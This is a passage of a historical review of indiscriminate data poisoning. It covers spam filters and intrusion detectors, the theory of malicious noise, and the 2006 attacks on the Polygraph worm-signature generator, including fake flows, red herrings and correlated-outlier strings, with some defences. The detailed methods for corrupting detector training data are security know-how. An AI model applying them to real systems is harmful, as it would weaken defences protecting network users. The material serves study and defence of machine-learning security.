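# Indiscriminate data poisoning: from the 2006 attacks on spam and intrusion detectors to bilevel optimization and after

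## What indiscriminate data poisoning is, and what was known before 2006

Indiscriminate data poisoning is the manipulation of a machine-learning system's training data so that the resulting model makes mistakes on ordinary inputs in general. The attacker does not need access to the model, only the ability to alter or contribute some of its training examples. Security researchers described the first attacks of this kind in 2006, against programs that detect computer worms and network intrusions. Others later extended the idea to spam filters and image-classifying neural networks.

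### How a classifier learns

A spam filter is a classifier: a function that sorts inputs, here e-mails, into classes, here spam and legitimate mail. It works on features, which are numbers describing the e-mail, such as how often each word of a vocabulary occurs in it. Nobody writes the function by hand. The filter's makers collect a training set of e-mails, each with a label that gives its class, and a learning algorithm (a learner, for short) searches a family of functions F for the one that fits these examples best. A loss function ℓ measures the misfit between the function's output f(x) and the label y; typically it is zero where the two agree. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the search as

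f* = argmin over f in F of [ Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f) ]

The sum is the training loss. J(f) is a regulariser, a penalty on complicated functions that can be as simple as the sum of the function's squared parameters. λ sets how much the penalty counts. The user of a filter cares instead about the test error, the share of mistakes on new e-mails not used in training. A low training loss is a guide to a low test error only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the training set. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity, and a poisoning attacker deliberately violates it.

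Many of the attacks concern linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and add a constant b to get a score, w·x + b. The sign of the score determines the class. Suppose a filter counts only the words "prize" and "meeting", with weights 2 and −1 and b = −1, and marks e-mails with positive scores as spam. An e-mail with "prize" twice and "meeting" once scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the filter marks it as spam. The decision boundary, where the score is zero, is a straight line with two features and a hyperplane with more.

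The support vector machine (SVM) is a particular way of choosing w and b. With labels written as y = +1 and y = −1, it minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The first term is the regulariser, and a small ‖w‖ means a wide margin between the boundary and the points nearest to it. The second is the hinge loss, with a constant C that sets the weight of misfit relative to margin width. A training point has zero loss if it lies on the correct side with an absolute score of at least 1. Otherwise, its loss rises linearly the further it falls short of that. The e-mail above, labelled spam, has y = +1 and zero loss. If someone relabels it as legitimate, y becomes −1 and the loss is 1 + 2 = 3.

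Most of what an attacker can do to an SVM follows from the form of its solution, w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where each αᵢ lies between 0 and C. Points well beyond the margin have αᵢ = 0, so deleting them and retraining would not change the result. The boundary depends only on the remaining points, the support vectors. No coefficient can exceed C, but each one multiplies its point's feature vector, so a point with extreme feature values can still move the boundary a long way. To produce curved boundaries, SVMs replace the dot products between feature vectors with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the rest of the method stays the same.

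### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Researchers now sort poisoning attacks by which inputs the poisoned model gets wrong. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, defines an indiscriminate attack as one that aims for the highest possible error on clean test inputs, a targeted attack as one that aims to get specific inputs misclassified, and a backdoor attack as one that aims to get any input misclassified if it contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a classifier that tells dogs from parrots. Indiscriminate poisoning skews the classifier's boundary so that it confuses dogs and parrots in general. Targeted poisoning makes it mistake one particular dog for a parrot, while it still classifies nearly all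 pictures correctly. Backdoor poisoning makes it classify any picture with a yellow sticker as a parrot.

Attacks also differ in the harm they do. An availability violation makes a system useless to its legitimate users, while an integrity violation lets malicious inputs through but leaves the system otherwise working. Indiscriminate poisoning normally violates availability, and the other two kinds violate integrity.

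Anyone with trustworthy test data can see that an indiscriminately poisoned model performs badly. The 2022 survey therefore rules the attack out where the victim hands the whole training process to an outside firm and checks the finished model before accepting it. But noticing the damage does not repair it, and an administrator whose intrusion detector blocks many legitimate connections may switch it off. Barreno and colleagues point out that this may be what the attacker wanted.

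How much harm an attacker can do depends partly on the poison share, the fraction of the training data that the attacker controls. The denominator varies between papers (all the data, one class, or only the clean data), so their percentages are hard to compare without checking which one each paper uses.

### Why spam filters and intrusion detectors came first

Spam filters and intrusion detectors get part of their data from the people whose messages and traffic they are meant to stop. They also have to keep changing as attackers adapt. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, recount how spammers first misspelled telltale words and padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail, then, in 2005, moved the text into attached images. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text in images. Spammers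 then covered the images with random noise.

A filter trained only once would soon be out of date under such conditions, so Biggio and Roli list frequent retraining on newly collected attacks among the standard defences. But each retraining takes in new data from the adversary. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that a learner that updates continuously is designed to change its decisions over time, which gives an adversary a chance to steer the change, and gradual steering may be hard to notice. They thought keeping the training data secret offered limited protection, since an adversary who knows anything about the problem can guess at much of the data.

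The same paper gave the field its first general vocabulary by classifying attacks along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack alters the training process through the training data, whereas an exploratory attack probes or analyses the finished model, for instance to find an intrusion that the detector already misses. Later authors mostly call the former "poisoning" and the latter "evasion". The second axis, specificity, is a continuum from targeted to indiscriminate, and the third is whether the attack is against integrity or availability. Barreno and colleagues describe the combinations for causative attacks on an intrusion detector as follows.

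| Causative attack | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Let one specific intrusion through | Cause enough errors to make the system unusable for one person or service |
| Indiscriminate | Let at least one intrusion through, no matter which | Cause enough errors to make the learner unusable |

The word "indiscriminate" has narrowed since then. In this table, it also covers an attacker who wants any one intrusion to succeed and otherwise leaves the detector working. Indiscriminate poisoning now refers only to the attacks in the lower right cell.

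The paper is much more tentative about defences. Its main proposal against causative attacks is stronger regularisation, on the grounds that an adversary has less influence over a learner that fits its training data less closely. This also reduces the influence of the honest data. A second proposal is to test the trained learner on a set of known intrusions and variants of them, and to suspect an attack if it misses unusually many. The paper reports no experiments on either proposal and describes its whole discussion of defences as speculative.

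### The theory of malicious noise

Long before 2006, theorists had asked whether learning is possible when someone tampers with the examples. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model in which a learner receives random examples of an unknown rule and must return, with high probability, a classifier whose error is below a chosen ε. The learner must succeed for every rule in a known family and every distribution of the examples. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) added errors to this model. Each time the learner requests an example, an adversary supplies it with fixed probability β, so the poison share is β on average. The adversary has unlimited computing power, knows the rule, the distribution and the learner's current state, and may return any point.

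Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a journal article of 1993, proved that learning to error ε in this model requires

β < ε / (1 + ε)

For an error of 5%, the poison share must therefore stay below 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, and for an error of 10%, below about 9.1%. In this model, each of the two classes has its own error rate, and the limit applies to the poison share within each class's examples.

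The proof constructs two situations that no learner can tell apart. Put in terms of mail, suppose that in world A newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate, and that in world B it is the other way round. Advertisements for pills are spam in both worlds, and private letters are legitimate in both. In world A newsletters make up a fraction ε of all spam, and invoices the same fraction of legitimate mail; in world B they change places. The adversary in world A uses its share β to slip in invoices labelled as spam and newsletters labelled as legitimate, and in world B does the reverse. Among the examples of spam, the learner then sees:

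- in world A, a fraction (1 − β)ε of newsletters and β of invoices;
- in world B, a fraction β of newsletters and (1 − β)ε of invoices.

The two mixtures are identical when β = (1 − β)ε, that is, when β = ε/(1 + ε), and the examples of legitimate mail match in the same way. With ε at 5%, the spam examples are 90.48% pill advertisements, 4.76% newsletters and 4.76% invoices in both worlds. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess about either newsletters or invoices is enough to make it misclassify 5% of a class. An adversary with a larger share can get the same effect by supplying honest examples part of the time.

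The argument doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it holds for every algorithm, however much computing time or data it has. It requires only that the family of rules contain two that disagree in this way. When the share is slightly below the limit, learning still requires many examples. If Δ is the distance between the actual share and the limit, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives a minimum number of examples of the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ, where d measures the richness of the family of rules. Reducing Δ from one percentage point to a tenth of a point multiplies the first term by a hundred.

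Errors chosen by an adversary do more harm than the same number of random errors. Many efficient algorithms can still reach any desired accuracy when labels flip independently at random, at any noise rate below one half, but against an adversary the learner's error essentially cannot go below the noise rate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates these older results.

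Kearns and Li also showed that a classifier that comes close to the fewest possible disagreements with a large enough sample reaches error ε with high probability, as long as β is below ε/4. For 5% error, that means a poison share below 1.25%. But finding such a classifier can take an impractical amount of computation. The guarantee also does not cover SVMs, because they minimise the hinge loss instead of the number of disagreements, and in the hinge loss a single point far on the wrong side can outweigh many small mistakes.

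Learners that train on only one class tolerate even less corruption. When a learner trains only on positive examples to find a rule of the form "all of these conditions hold" over n yes-or-no features, the share of corrupted examples it can tolerate is below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the permitted error. With 101 features and a permitted error of 5%, that limit is 0.05%. Anomaly detectors that train only on normal traffic resemble this case, although the theorem again describes the worst distribution, which real network traffic may not match.

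The theory gives someone attacking or defending an existing filter no method for finding harmful training points when the data and the learner are fixed. It shows that a bad case exists, and the proof chooses the distribution of the mail as well as the poison. The error it proves unavoidable is also fairly small when the poison share is small. In the worst case, a poison share of β forces an error of β/(1 − β), so 1% poison forces an error of about 1%. Much greater damage from a small share has to come from how a particular learner turns examples into decisions, which security researchers began to study in 2006.

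### The usual chronology

The most accessible account of what followed is a survey by Cinà and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023. They date the first indiscriminate poisoning to 2006 and credit three groups, led by Perdisci, Barreno and Newsome. These attacks and their successors were heuristic, meaning that their designers relied on insight into one application and had no common mathematical formulation. According to the survey, indiscriminate poisoning was first formulated in 2012 as a bilevel problem, in which the attacker's optimization contains the victim's training as a second optimization. Since then researchers have studied either heavy alterations to a small fraction of the training points or slight alterations to all of them. The outline is useful, but some of its authors took part in the events. Battista Biggio co-wrote the 2011 and 2012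 attacks on SVMs that the survey treats as pioneering, and the similar history in Biggio and Roli is hardly independent support, since both of them also co-wrote the survey. At least one of the 2006 attacks also doesn't fit the survey's own definitions of indiscriminate poisoning. Barreno and colleagues analyse only one attack, which gradually moves a spherical anomaly detector towards a chosen point, and they describe it as targeted and directed at integrity.

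## Two attacks of 2006 on a worm-signature generator

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine by exploiting a flaw in their software. Intrusion detection systems recognise worms by signatures, byte patterns that occur in the worm's network traffic and rarely elsewhere. In the early 2000s security experts wrote signatures by hand, hours or days after an outbreak began, while a fast worm could infect most vulnerable machines within hours. Several research groups therefore built programs that learn signatures from captured traffic. Two 2006 papers described attacks on one of these programs, Polygraph, through its training data. An outside team added fake traffic to the data. Polygraph's designers then showed that genuine, correctly labelled worm traffic could do similar harm.

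### How Polygraph learns a signature

Earlier signature generators looked for one long string of bytes common to all copies of a worm. A polymorphic worm defeats them by re-encoding itself at every infection, so that no long string stays the same. Newsome, Karp and Song pointed out in *Polygraph* (2005) that such a worm cannot change everything, because some bytes must stay fixed for the exploit to work. They examined more than fifteen known flaws and found that nearly all of them required such fixed strings, or invariants. Most invariants are short, and any one of them occasionally appears in harmless traffic, but several appear together much less often.

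Polygraph learns from two pools of flows, a flow being the data sent over one network connection. A separate program, the flow classifier, puts flows that look like attacks into the suspicious pool and others into the innocuous pool. The flow classifier may be crude: it may, for instance, treat everything sent to a decoy machine as suspicious. Or it may be accurate but too slow to check all traffic. Polygraph turns its verdicts on a few flows into a fast test for all of them. It first collects tokens, which are strings of two or more bytes that recur in enough of the suspicious flows, and then builds three kinds of signature:

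- A conjunction signature is a set of tokens. It matches a flow that contains all of them, in any order.
- A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order.
- A Bayes signature gives each token a score and matches a flow if the scores of the tokens in it add up to more than a threshold.

The Bayes score of a token t is

log [ P(t | suspicious) / P(t | innocuous) ]

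where each probability is roughly the share of flows in that pool that contain t. With natural logarithms, a token found in half of the suspicious flows and in one innocuous flow in 10,000 scores ln(0.5/0.0001), or about 8.5. A token equally common in both pools scores zero. Adding up the scores makes sense only if tokens occur independently of one another, which is the "naive" assumption of a naive Bayes classifier. Polygraph sets the threshold by trial on its own pools. It accepts a small fixed percentage of false positives (innocuous flows that the signature flags) and within that limit makes the false negatives (worm flows that it misses) as few as possible.

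Newsome and colleagues tested the system on simulated worms with perfect polymorphism, in which every byte that could vary was random. For one worm that attacks web servers, the best single token wrongly flagged 0.008% of 125,301 ordinary web requests, or about ten. The Bayes signature did no better. The conjunction signature flagged three requests, and the token-subsequence signature flagged one. None of the signatures missed a worm flow, and three samples of the worm were enough to learn them.

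If a harmless flow gets into the suspicious pool, the invariants are no longer common to all the flows there, and a simple conjunction learner fails. Polygraph therefore sorts the suspicious flows into clusters before it extracts conjunction and token-subsequence signatures. Each flow starts as its own cluster. For every pair of clusters, the program computes the signature the merged cluster would have and counts the innocuous flows that signature would match, then merges the pair with the fewest matches. It repeats this until every possible merger would produce a signature that matches too many innocuous flows, then publishes a signature for each cluster of at least three flows. The procedure is greedy because it takes the best merger at each step and never undoes one.

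The Bayes signature needs no clustering. It tolerates noise as long as the invariants occur in at least 20% of the suspicious flows, the minimum for a string to count as a token. In tests with five worm flows and up to 50 ordinary web requests in the suspicious pool, the Bayes signature worked until noise made up more than 80% of the pool and then missed every worm flow. The clustered signatures still recognised the worm at 91% noise, though some extra signatures built from the noise caused false positives. The often-quoted 80% tolerance therefore applies only to the Bayes signature. The experiments drew the noise at random from ordinary traffic.

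The 2005 paper discusses deliberate attacks, including two that became important a year later. In one, a worm includes certain strings at first and later drops them. In the other, the attacker plants harmless-looking flows in the innocuous pool. The paper also reports an experiment in which each of a worm's roughly 900 variable bytes took one of only two values. The samples then shared many strings by coincidence, and the conjunction and token-subsequence learners needed more samples to find a usable signature. The first indiscriminate poisoning therefore arguably dates to 2005, not 2006 as the survey by Cinà and colleagues has it. However, the designers considered these attacks manageable and expected the Bayes signature to withstand both the dropped strings and the coincidental ones.

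### Fake flows in the suspicious pool

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, May 2006) replaced the random noise with designed noise. The worm sends one or more fake flows along with each copy of itself, to the same destination. A fake makes the same kind of request as the worm and has a similar mix of bytes, but it lacks the invariants and infects nothing. Most flow classifiers of the time would have put both into the suspicious pool, because a decoy machine records whatever it receives, and a detector that flags computers for probing many addresses treats all their traffic as suspicious.

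To mislead the clustering, each fake contains some random strings copied from the one worm flow that it accompanies. Suppose the pool holds three worm flows, w₁, w₂ and w₃, and their fakes f₁, f₂ and f₃. The possible mergers at the first step look like this:

| Merger | What the two flows have in common | Innocuous flows that match |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ with w₂ | The worm's invariants | Very few |
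| w₁ with f₁ | Random strings copied from w₁ | Practically none |
| w₁ with f₂, or f₁ with f₂ | Standard parts of any web request | Very many |

The greedy algorithm merges w₁ with f₁ because the long random strings they share are even rarer in normal traffic than the invariants. If any given byte matches by chance with probability q, strings with a total length of m bytes match with probability qᵐ, so the attacker only has to make the random strings longer in total than the invariants. In the experiments, each fake shared two random five-byte strings with its worm flow. The worm's most distinctive invariant was two bytes long and occurred in 7 of 100,459 innocuous flows.

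Once w₁ and f₁ are in the same cluster, adding any other flow would leave only the standard parts of a request in common. The algorithm therefore pairs off the remaining flows in the same way and stops. The resulting signatures consist of random strings that the worm will not produce again. With only one fake per worm flow, the clusters are also below the minimum size of three. The attack can still fail by accident, because two worm flows sometimes share a random string of their own. Together with the invariants, this string may match no innocuous flow either. Merging the two worm flows then ties with merging a worm flow and its fake, and the program may choose to merge the two worm flows.

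The design of the fakes matters more than their number. *Hamsa* (Li, Sanghi et al., 2006), which presents a rival signature generator, gives an example in which 1% noise defeats the clustering. The suspicious pool contains 99 copies of each of three versions of a worm, plus one harmless flow for each version. All worm flows contain the same three invariants, but each version also shares four tokens with its harmless flow. If all the tokens are equally frequent in normal traffic and independent of each other, four of them together are rarer than three, so the algorithm merges each version with its harmless flow. The invariants then drop out of all three signatures.

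The paired strings do not affect the Bayes signature, because each occurs in too few flows to become a token. An attacker could flood the pool with five fakes per worm flow, so that the invariants occur in only a sixth of the suspicious flows, below the 20% minimum. Perdisci and colleagues found a method that needs only one or two fakes per worm flow. The attacker takes a string that occurs in 5% to 20% of ordinary traffic, such as a browser's name, and cuts it into overlapping pieces. "Firefox/0.10.1" gives six pieces of nine characters, of which "Firefox/0" and "irefox/0." are the first two. The attacker puts the pieces into the fakes but not into the worm flows.

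Suppose the browser's name occurs in 10% of ordinary requests and each piece in half of the suspicious flows. Each piece becomes a token that scores ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6. An ordinary request from this browser contains all six pieces and scores about 9.7, because the learner assumes the pieces are independent and counts a single observation six times. A worm flow scores only about 8.5 from its invariant, if the invariant occurs in half of the suspicious flows and one innocuous flow in 10,000. No threshold can therefore catch the worm without also flagging a tenth of all ordinary requests.

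Polygraph's code was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They tested it on web requests recorded on an academic network in late 2004. About 300 strings in a sample of 5,000 requests had a suitable frequency, so an attacker has many to choose from. In their strongest test of the Bayes signature, the suspicious pool held ten worm flows, each with one fake flow. They raised the threshold in steps of 0.5. At 9.5, the highest value that still caught the worm, the signature flagged 11.74% of the innocuous pool. Any higher threshold missed every worm flow.

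Polygraph's designers recommended generating all three signatures and using whichever made the fewest errors, so an attacker has to spoil all three at once. Perdisci and colleagues simulated such an attack with five worm flows and two pairs of common strings. They counted a conjunction or token-subsequence signature as defeated if it did not match the worm, and the Bayes signature as defeated if it produced more than 1% false positives at a threshold that still detected the worm.

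| Share of runs in which the attack succeeded | First pair of strings, one fake per worm flow | First pair, two fakes | Second pair, one fake | Second pair, two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction signature | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Token-subsequence signature | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes signature | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three together | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

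The results for the first pair of strings come from 45 runs and those for the second from 20, so the 20% represents only four successes. The attack is clearly unreliable with a single fake per worm flow. With two, it succeeded in more than half the runs at a noise level of 67%, which is below the 80% that Polygraph's Bayes signature had tolerated when the noise was random.

These percentages are shares of the suspicious pool, but they are not quite poison shares, because the attacker also wrote the worm flows and so controlled the entire pool. But the ten fakes in the test of the Bayes signature are only about 0.01% of the training data if both pools are counted. Polygraph is easy to influence because it learns what a worm looks like from a handful of flows.

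The attack does two kinds of harm. Useless conjunction and token-subsequence signatures let the worm through without disrupting legitimate traffic, which is what Barreno and colleagues call an integrity violation. A Bayes signature that blocks more than a tenth of all web requests is an availability violation, which is closer to what researchers now call indiscriminate poisoning.

Perdisci and colleagues considered two repairs. The first was to filter out flows that contain pieces of common strings, but a defender would have very many possible pieces to check, the worm can switch strings over time, and the filter might delete strings that a good signature needs. The second was to have the Bayes signature count each byte of a flow towards only one token, so that overlapping pieces would no longer multiply the score. They thought an attacker could get around this by using several separate strings,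 though the false-positive rate would be lower. They saw the flow classifier, which has to keep the fakes out, as the underlying problem.

### Correctly labelled samples that mislead

Accurate flow classifiers already existed, such as dynamic taint analysis, which follows data from the network through a running server and raises an alarm if the data take control of the program. A fake flow does not take control of the program, so such a classifier would never put it in the suspicious pool. In *Paragraph* (September 2006), Newsome, Karp and Song therefore argued that a sound classifier would prevent the attack by Perdisci and colleagues. They then asked what an attacker could still do if every label was correct.

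They called such an attacker "delusive", a word that researchers studying image classifiers later reused. A delusive attacker supplies only genuine worm flows but chooses every byte not needed to exploit the flaw. In a "red herring" attack, the attacker puts spurious strings into the worm flows so that the learner includes them in the signature. Later worm flows that lack those strings escape detection.

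The randomized version of this attack is simple enough to calculate. The attacker picks a spurious strings and includes each of them in each worm flow with probability p, independently of the others. A string gets into the conjunction signature only if all s training samples contain it, which happens with probability pˢ. On average a·pˢ strings survive. A new worm flow matches the signature only if it contains every survivor, and the chance of that is p raised to the number of survivors. The expected false-negative rate is therefore

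F(s) ≈ 1 − p^(a·pˢ)

Newsome and colleagues' equation for this uses the average number of survivors instead of the actual number. The exact expectation is 1 − (1 − pˢ(1 − p))ᵃ. The two results differ by about a tenth of a percentage point in the next example.

To find the most harmful p, rewrite p^(a·pˢ) as e^(a·pˢ·ln p). F is largest where −pˢ ln p is largest. The derivative of that expression is −pˢ⁻¹(s ln p + 1), which is zero when ln p = −1/s. The attacker's best choice is therefore p = e^(−1/s), and it gives

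F(s) ≈ 1 − e^(−a/(e·s))

With 400 spurious strings and 100 samples, the best p is e^(−0.01), or about 0.99. Then 400/e ≈ 147 of the strings survive in the signature, and a new worm flow contains all of them with probability 0.99005¹⁴⁷ ≈ 0.23. The signature therefore misses about 77% of worm flows, even after the learner has seen 100 correctly labelled examples. By the same formula, an attacker who chooses p accordingly can keep the miss rate at one half until the learner has about 212 samples, whereas three samples are enough without the spurious strings.

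Because the best p depends on s, the attacker has to decide when he wants the signature to fail. The formula gives these false-negative rates for 400 strings:

| p | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ~100% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.995 | 85% | 70% | 1.3% |
| 0.999 | 33% | 30% | 14% |

With a low p, the first signatures are useless, but the learner soon recovers. With a high p, each signature catches most worm flows, but the remaining errors last a long time. Newsome and colleagues checked the prediction by generating worm flows with 400 two-byte strings, training the conjunction learner on them and testing each signature on 1,000 more flows. The measured rates agreed with the formula.

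This attack doesn't violate stationarity, because the worm flows that the signature misses come from the same distribution as the training samples. In terms of Valiant's model, the attacker doesn't need to corrupt any examples, because he chooses a distribution on which conjunctions take many examples to learn.

In the dropped red herring attack, the distribution of worm flows does change. At first every worm flow contains all *a* spurious strings, so all of them enter the signature. The attacker then leaves one out, and the signature misses every new worm flow until the learner obtains a sample without that string and publishes an update. The attacker then drops another string. If the learner updates after every sample, the false-negative rate stays at 100% until the learner has collected *a* samples, then falls to zero. Unlike the randomized attack, this one requires the worm to detect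 when a new signature is in use. Reacting late does the attacker little harm, though, and any time the defenders need to distribute an update helps him.

What such a delay is worth to a worm depends on how fast it spreads in the meantime. Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that probes internet addresses at random. There are V = 1,000,000 vulnerable machines among N = 2³² addresses, and the learner monitors L = 1,000 addresses. The learner recognises every worm flow that reaches it and distributes a new signature to everyone at once. On average, the worm makes N/L probes between one sample and the next. Each probe reaches a given machine and gets past the signature with probability F/N, so the number U of vulnerable machines that are still uninfected shrinks as

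U(s) = U(s−1) · (1 − F(s−1)/N)^(N/L)

The factor that multiplies U(s−1) is very nearly 1 − F/L, so as long as the signature misses everything, the worm infects another thousandth of the remaining machines for each sample the learner collects. After s samples, the infected share is about 1 − e^(−s/1000). The paper assumes that the learner needs five samples of a polymorphic worm without spurious strings, by which time the worm has infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. The dropped red herring attack with 400 strings raises the number of infected machines to 330,000, or 33%, and the randomized attack with p = 0.999 raises it to 305,000.

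The assumption that updates arrive instantly favours the defenders, while the assumption that the attacker drops a string the moment an update appears favours him. The result also depends heavily on the number of monitored addresses. With 10,000 instead of 1,000, the same formula gives about 4% for the dropped red herring attack. Wider monitoring would therefore help considerably even with the same learner, but the attacker can respond with more strings.

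### Making the worm inseparable from normal traffic

Red herrings barely affect the Bayes signature, so the designers' optimism in 2005 was justified on this point. The spurious strings raise the scores of worm flows, but the threshold depends on the scores of innocuous flows, which don't contain them. When the worm stops including the strings, its score returns to its original level, which is still above the threshold.

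What Newsome and colleagues call an inseparability attack does work against it. They looked for spurious strings that tend to occur together in a small part of ordinary traffic, for example in one type of request. In their "correlated outlier" attack, each worm flow contains a random fraction β of these a strings. Let q be the share of innocuous flows that contain any given one of them, and P(W) the share that contain the worm's invariants. Each spurious string multiplies the odds that a flow is a worm by β/q, and the invariants multiply them by 1/P(W). An ordinary request of the chosen type contains all a strings. It outscores the worm if

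(β/q)ᵃ ≥ (β/q)^(βa) / P(W)

If there are ten strings, each worm flow contains three of them, and q = 5%, then the ratio β/q is 6. The ordinary request contains seven more of the strings than the worm does, and 6⁷ is about 280,000, so the attack succeeds if the invariants occur in at least one innocuous flow in 280,000. In the traffic that Perdisci and colleagues recorded, the worm's distinctive invariant occurred in about one flow in 14,000, roughly 20 times the required rate.

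As with the fake flows, the learner must then either block legitimate requests of the chosen type or miss the worm altogether. But this time every label is correct, and more samples don't fix the problem. The attacker can also choose which legitimate requests are at risk. Both attacks on the Bayes signature depend on its false assumption that strings occur independently, which makes strings that always occur together count as separate evidence. Newsome and colleagues expected the same attack to work on Bayesian spam filters, which another group poisoned by different means in 2008.

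The evidence is weaker here than for the red herrings. It is a calculation of which parameter values satisfy the condition, whereas Perdisci and colleagues measured error rates on recorded traffic. The attacker also has to guess q without seeing the innocuous pool. But according to the calculation, his guess can be well off and the attack will still work, and he can make guessing easier by planting flows with the chosen strings in that pool in advance.

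### How far the defences reach

An accurate flow classifier stops the fake flows but not the red herrings or the correlated strings, which occur in real worm flows. It is also harder to obtain than the reply to Perdisci and colleagues suggests. Taint analysis slows a server considerably, so defenders can run it only on selected machines. Perdisci and colleagues had left it out of their study, arguing that the existing tools worked only for worms that attack applications, not the operating system, and that almost all published signature generators relied on network traffic alone.

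Polygraph's clustering does not protect against red herrings either. If the algorithm puts all worm flows into one cluster, the signature is the same as without clustering. If it splits them, each cluster's signature requires at least as many spurious strings as that single signature, and together the signatures match no more worm flows than it would.

To keep worm traffic out of the innocuous pool, Polygraph's designers had proposed using traffic recorded about a month earlier, before the attacker knew which flaw he would exploit. This prevents him from planting the invariants, but he can plant spurious strings long before he finds a flaw and build them into the worm later.

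Hamsa, the generator by Li and colleagues, came with a mathematical guarantee of resilience against worms that vary everything except their invariants. Like Polygraph's conjunction learner, it combines tokens, but it stops adding them once the signature matches few enough innocuous flows, so the signature picks up fewer spurious strings. With 400 strings, p = 0.995 and 100 samples, Newsome and colleagues found that Hamsa had a false-negative rate of 5%, against 70% for Polygraph. They also noted that the guarantee covers only the worm flows in the suspicious pool, and later worm flows may differ. An attacker who can add noise to that pool can influence which spurious strings Hamsa selects, and then drop them one by one.

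The defence that Newsome and colleagues considered most promising extends the analysis of the monitored server to identify which bytes of a request caused the takeover. A signature built only from those bytes leaves out red herrings, because they have no effect on the program. However, such monitors must run the vulnerable software themselves, whereas a pattern-based learner can sit at a network gateway and copy the passing traffic.

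### Limits for every learner of this kind

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that part of Polygraph's problem affects all learners that extract patterns from traffic. In their model, a learner classifies one flow at a time, sees its label, which is always correct, and may then revise its signature in any way. The true signature is a conjunction of n tokens. For each token, the attacker has created r − 1 decoys that the learner cannot distinguish from the real one, so each position has r candidates and there are rⁿ possible signatures.

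An attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least n log₂ r mistakes. The attacker presents a flow that contains half of the candidates for one position and all of the candidates for the others. The flow is malicious exactly when the real token is in the included half. Because a deterministic learner's answer is predictable, the attacker can always choose a real token that makes that answer wrong. Each mistake eliminates half of the candidates, and the attacker can repeat this log₂ r times for each of the n positions. Someone writing an actual worm cannot choose the invariants, because the flaw it exploits dictates them. But if the candidates look alike to the learner, it can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. The bound for learners that use randomness is therefore ½ n log₂ r mistakes on average.

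With two invariants and 200 decoys for each, the deterministic bound is only about 15 mistakes. Winnow, an older learning algorithm that Newsome and colleagues had recommended for study, comes close to this bound, making on the order of n(log r + log n) mistakes. Under the dropped red herring attack, Polygraph's conjunction learner can make 400 mistakes on the same 400 decoys.

The difference arises because it tends to avoid false alarms. Venkataraman and colleagues also proved that an attacker can force a learner that never flags a harmless flow to miss n(r − 1) malicious ones, exactly 400 in this example. If the learner must instead never miss a worm flow, the attacker can make it flag rⁿ − 1 harmless ones, here 40,400. A learner that accepts errors of both kinds makes far fewer in total, but some of them will block legitimate traffic, which administrators often won't accept.

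All these bounds assume that the attacker can find convincing decoys and that the learner has to classify every conceivable flow correctly. In practice the learner only needs to be right about worms and the harmless traffic that regularly occurs. If few of the signature's tokens appear together in normal traffic, the bound becomes much weaker. For a signature of ten tokens with 201 candidates each, the general bound is about 77 mistakes. If at most five of the ten appear together in normal traffic, the corresponding bound for linear classifiers is about 8. A weaker lower bound doesn't prove that any learner can achieve it, but Venkataraman and colleagues concluded that pattern extraction may still work against such worms, provided that few or none of the samples are mislabelled.

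## Poisoning of anomaly detectors, 2006 to 2010

Polygraph can recognise a worm only after seeing samples of it. An anomaly detector learns from normal traffic alone and flags whatever differs too much from it, so it can in principle catch new attacks. But like a spam filter, it must keep retraining, and some of the new data may come from an attacker. Between 2006 and 2010, researchers, most of them at Berkeley, calculated how far an attacker can shift what such a detector treats as normal, and tested some of the results on recorded traffic.

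### Dragging a sphere towards an intrusion

The simplest anomaly detector represents every event, such as an e-mail or a web request, as a point in a space of features. It computes the mean of its training points and accepts anything within a fixed distance R of that mean. The accepted region is a sphere, or a hypersphere if there are more than three features. When the detector retrains, it adds only points it has accepted to its training set. An attacker therefore gains nothing by repeatedly submitting the intrusion itself, because the detector rejects it and never trains on it.

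The analysis of this detector grew out of work on a detector for e-mail viruses. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, recalls that he and his colleagues had built the virus detector without considering that someone might contaminate its training data. Its first stage was a one-class SVM, which trains on normal examples only. In a master's thesis of December 2005, Nelson studied the sphere instead because it was easier to analyse. He hoped to extend the results to the one-class SVM, but nobody had done so by 2010. The sphere analysis appeared in 2006 in the paper by Barreno and colleagues and in a workshop paper by Nelson and Joseph, *Bounding an attack's complexity for a simple learning model*.

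In this analysis, the attacker knows the detector's exact state and supplies every new training point once the attack begins. The only assumption that favours the defender is that the detector never discards a training point.

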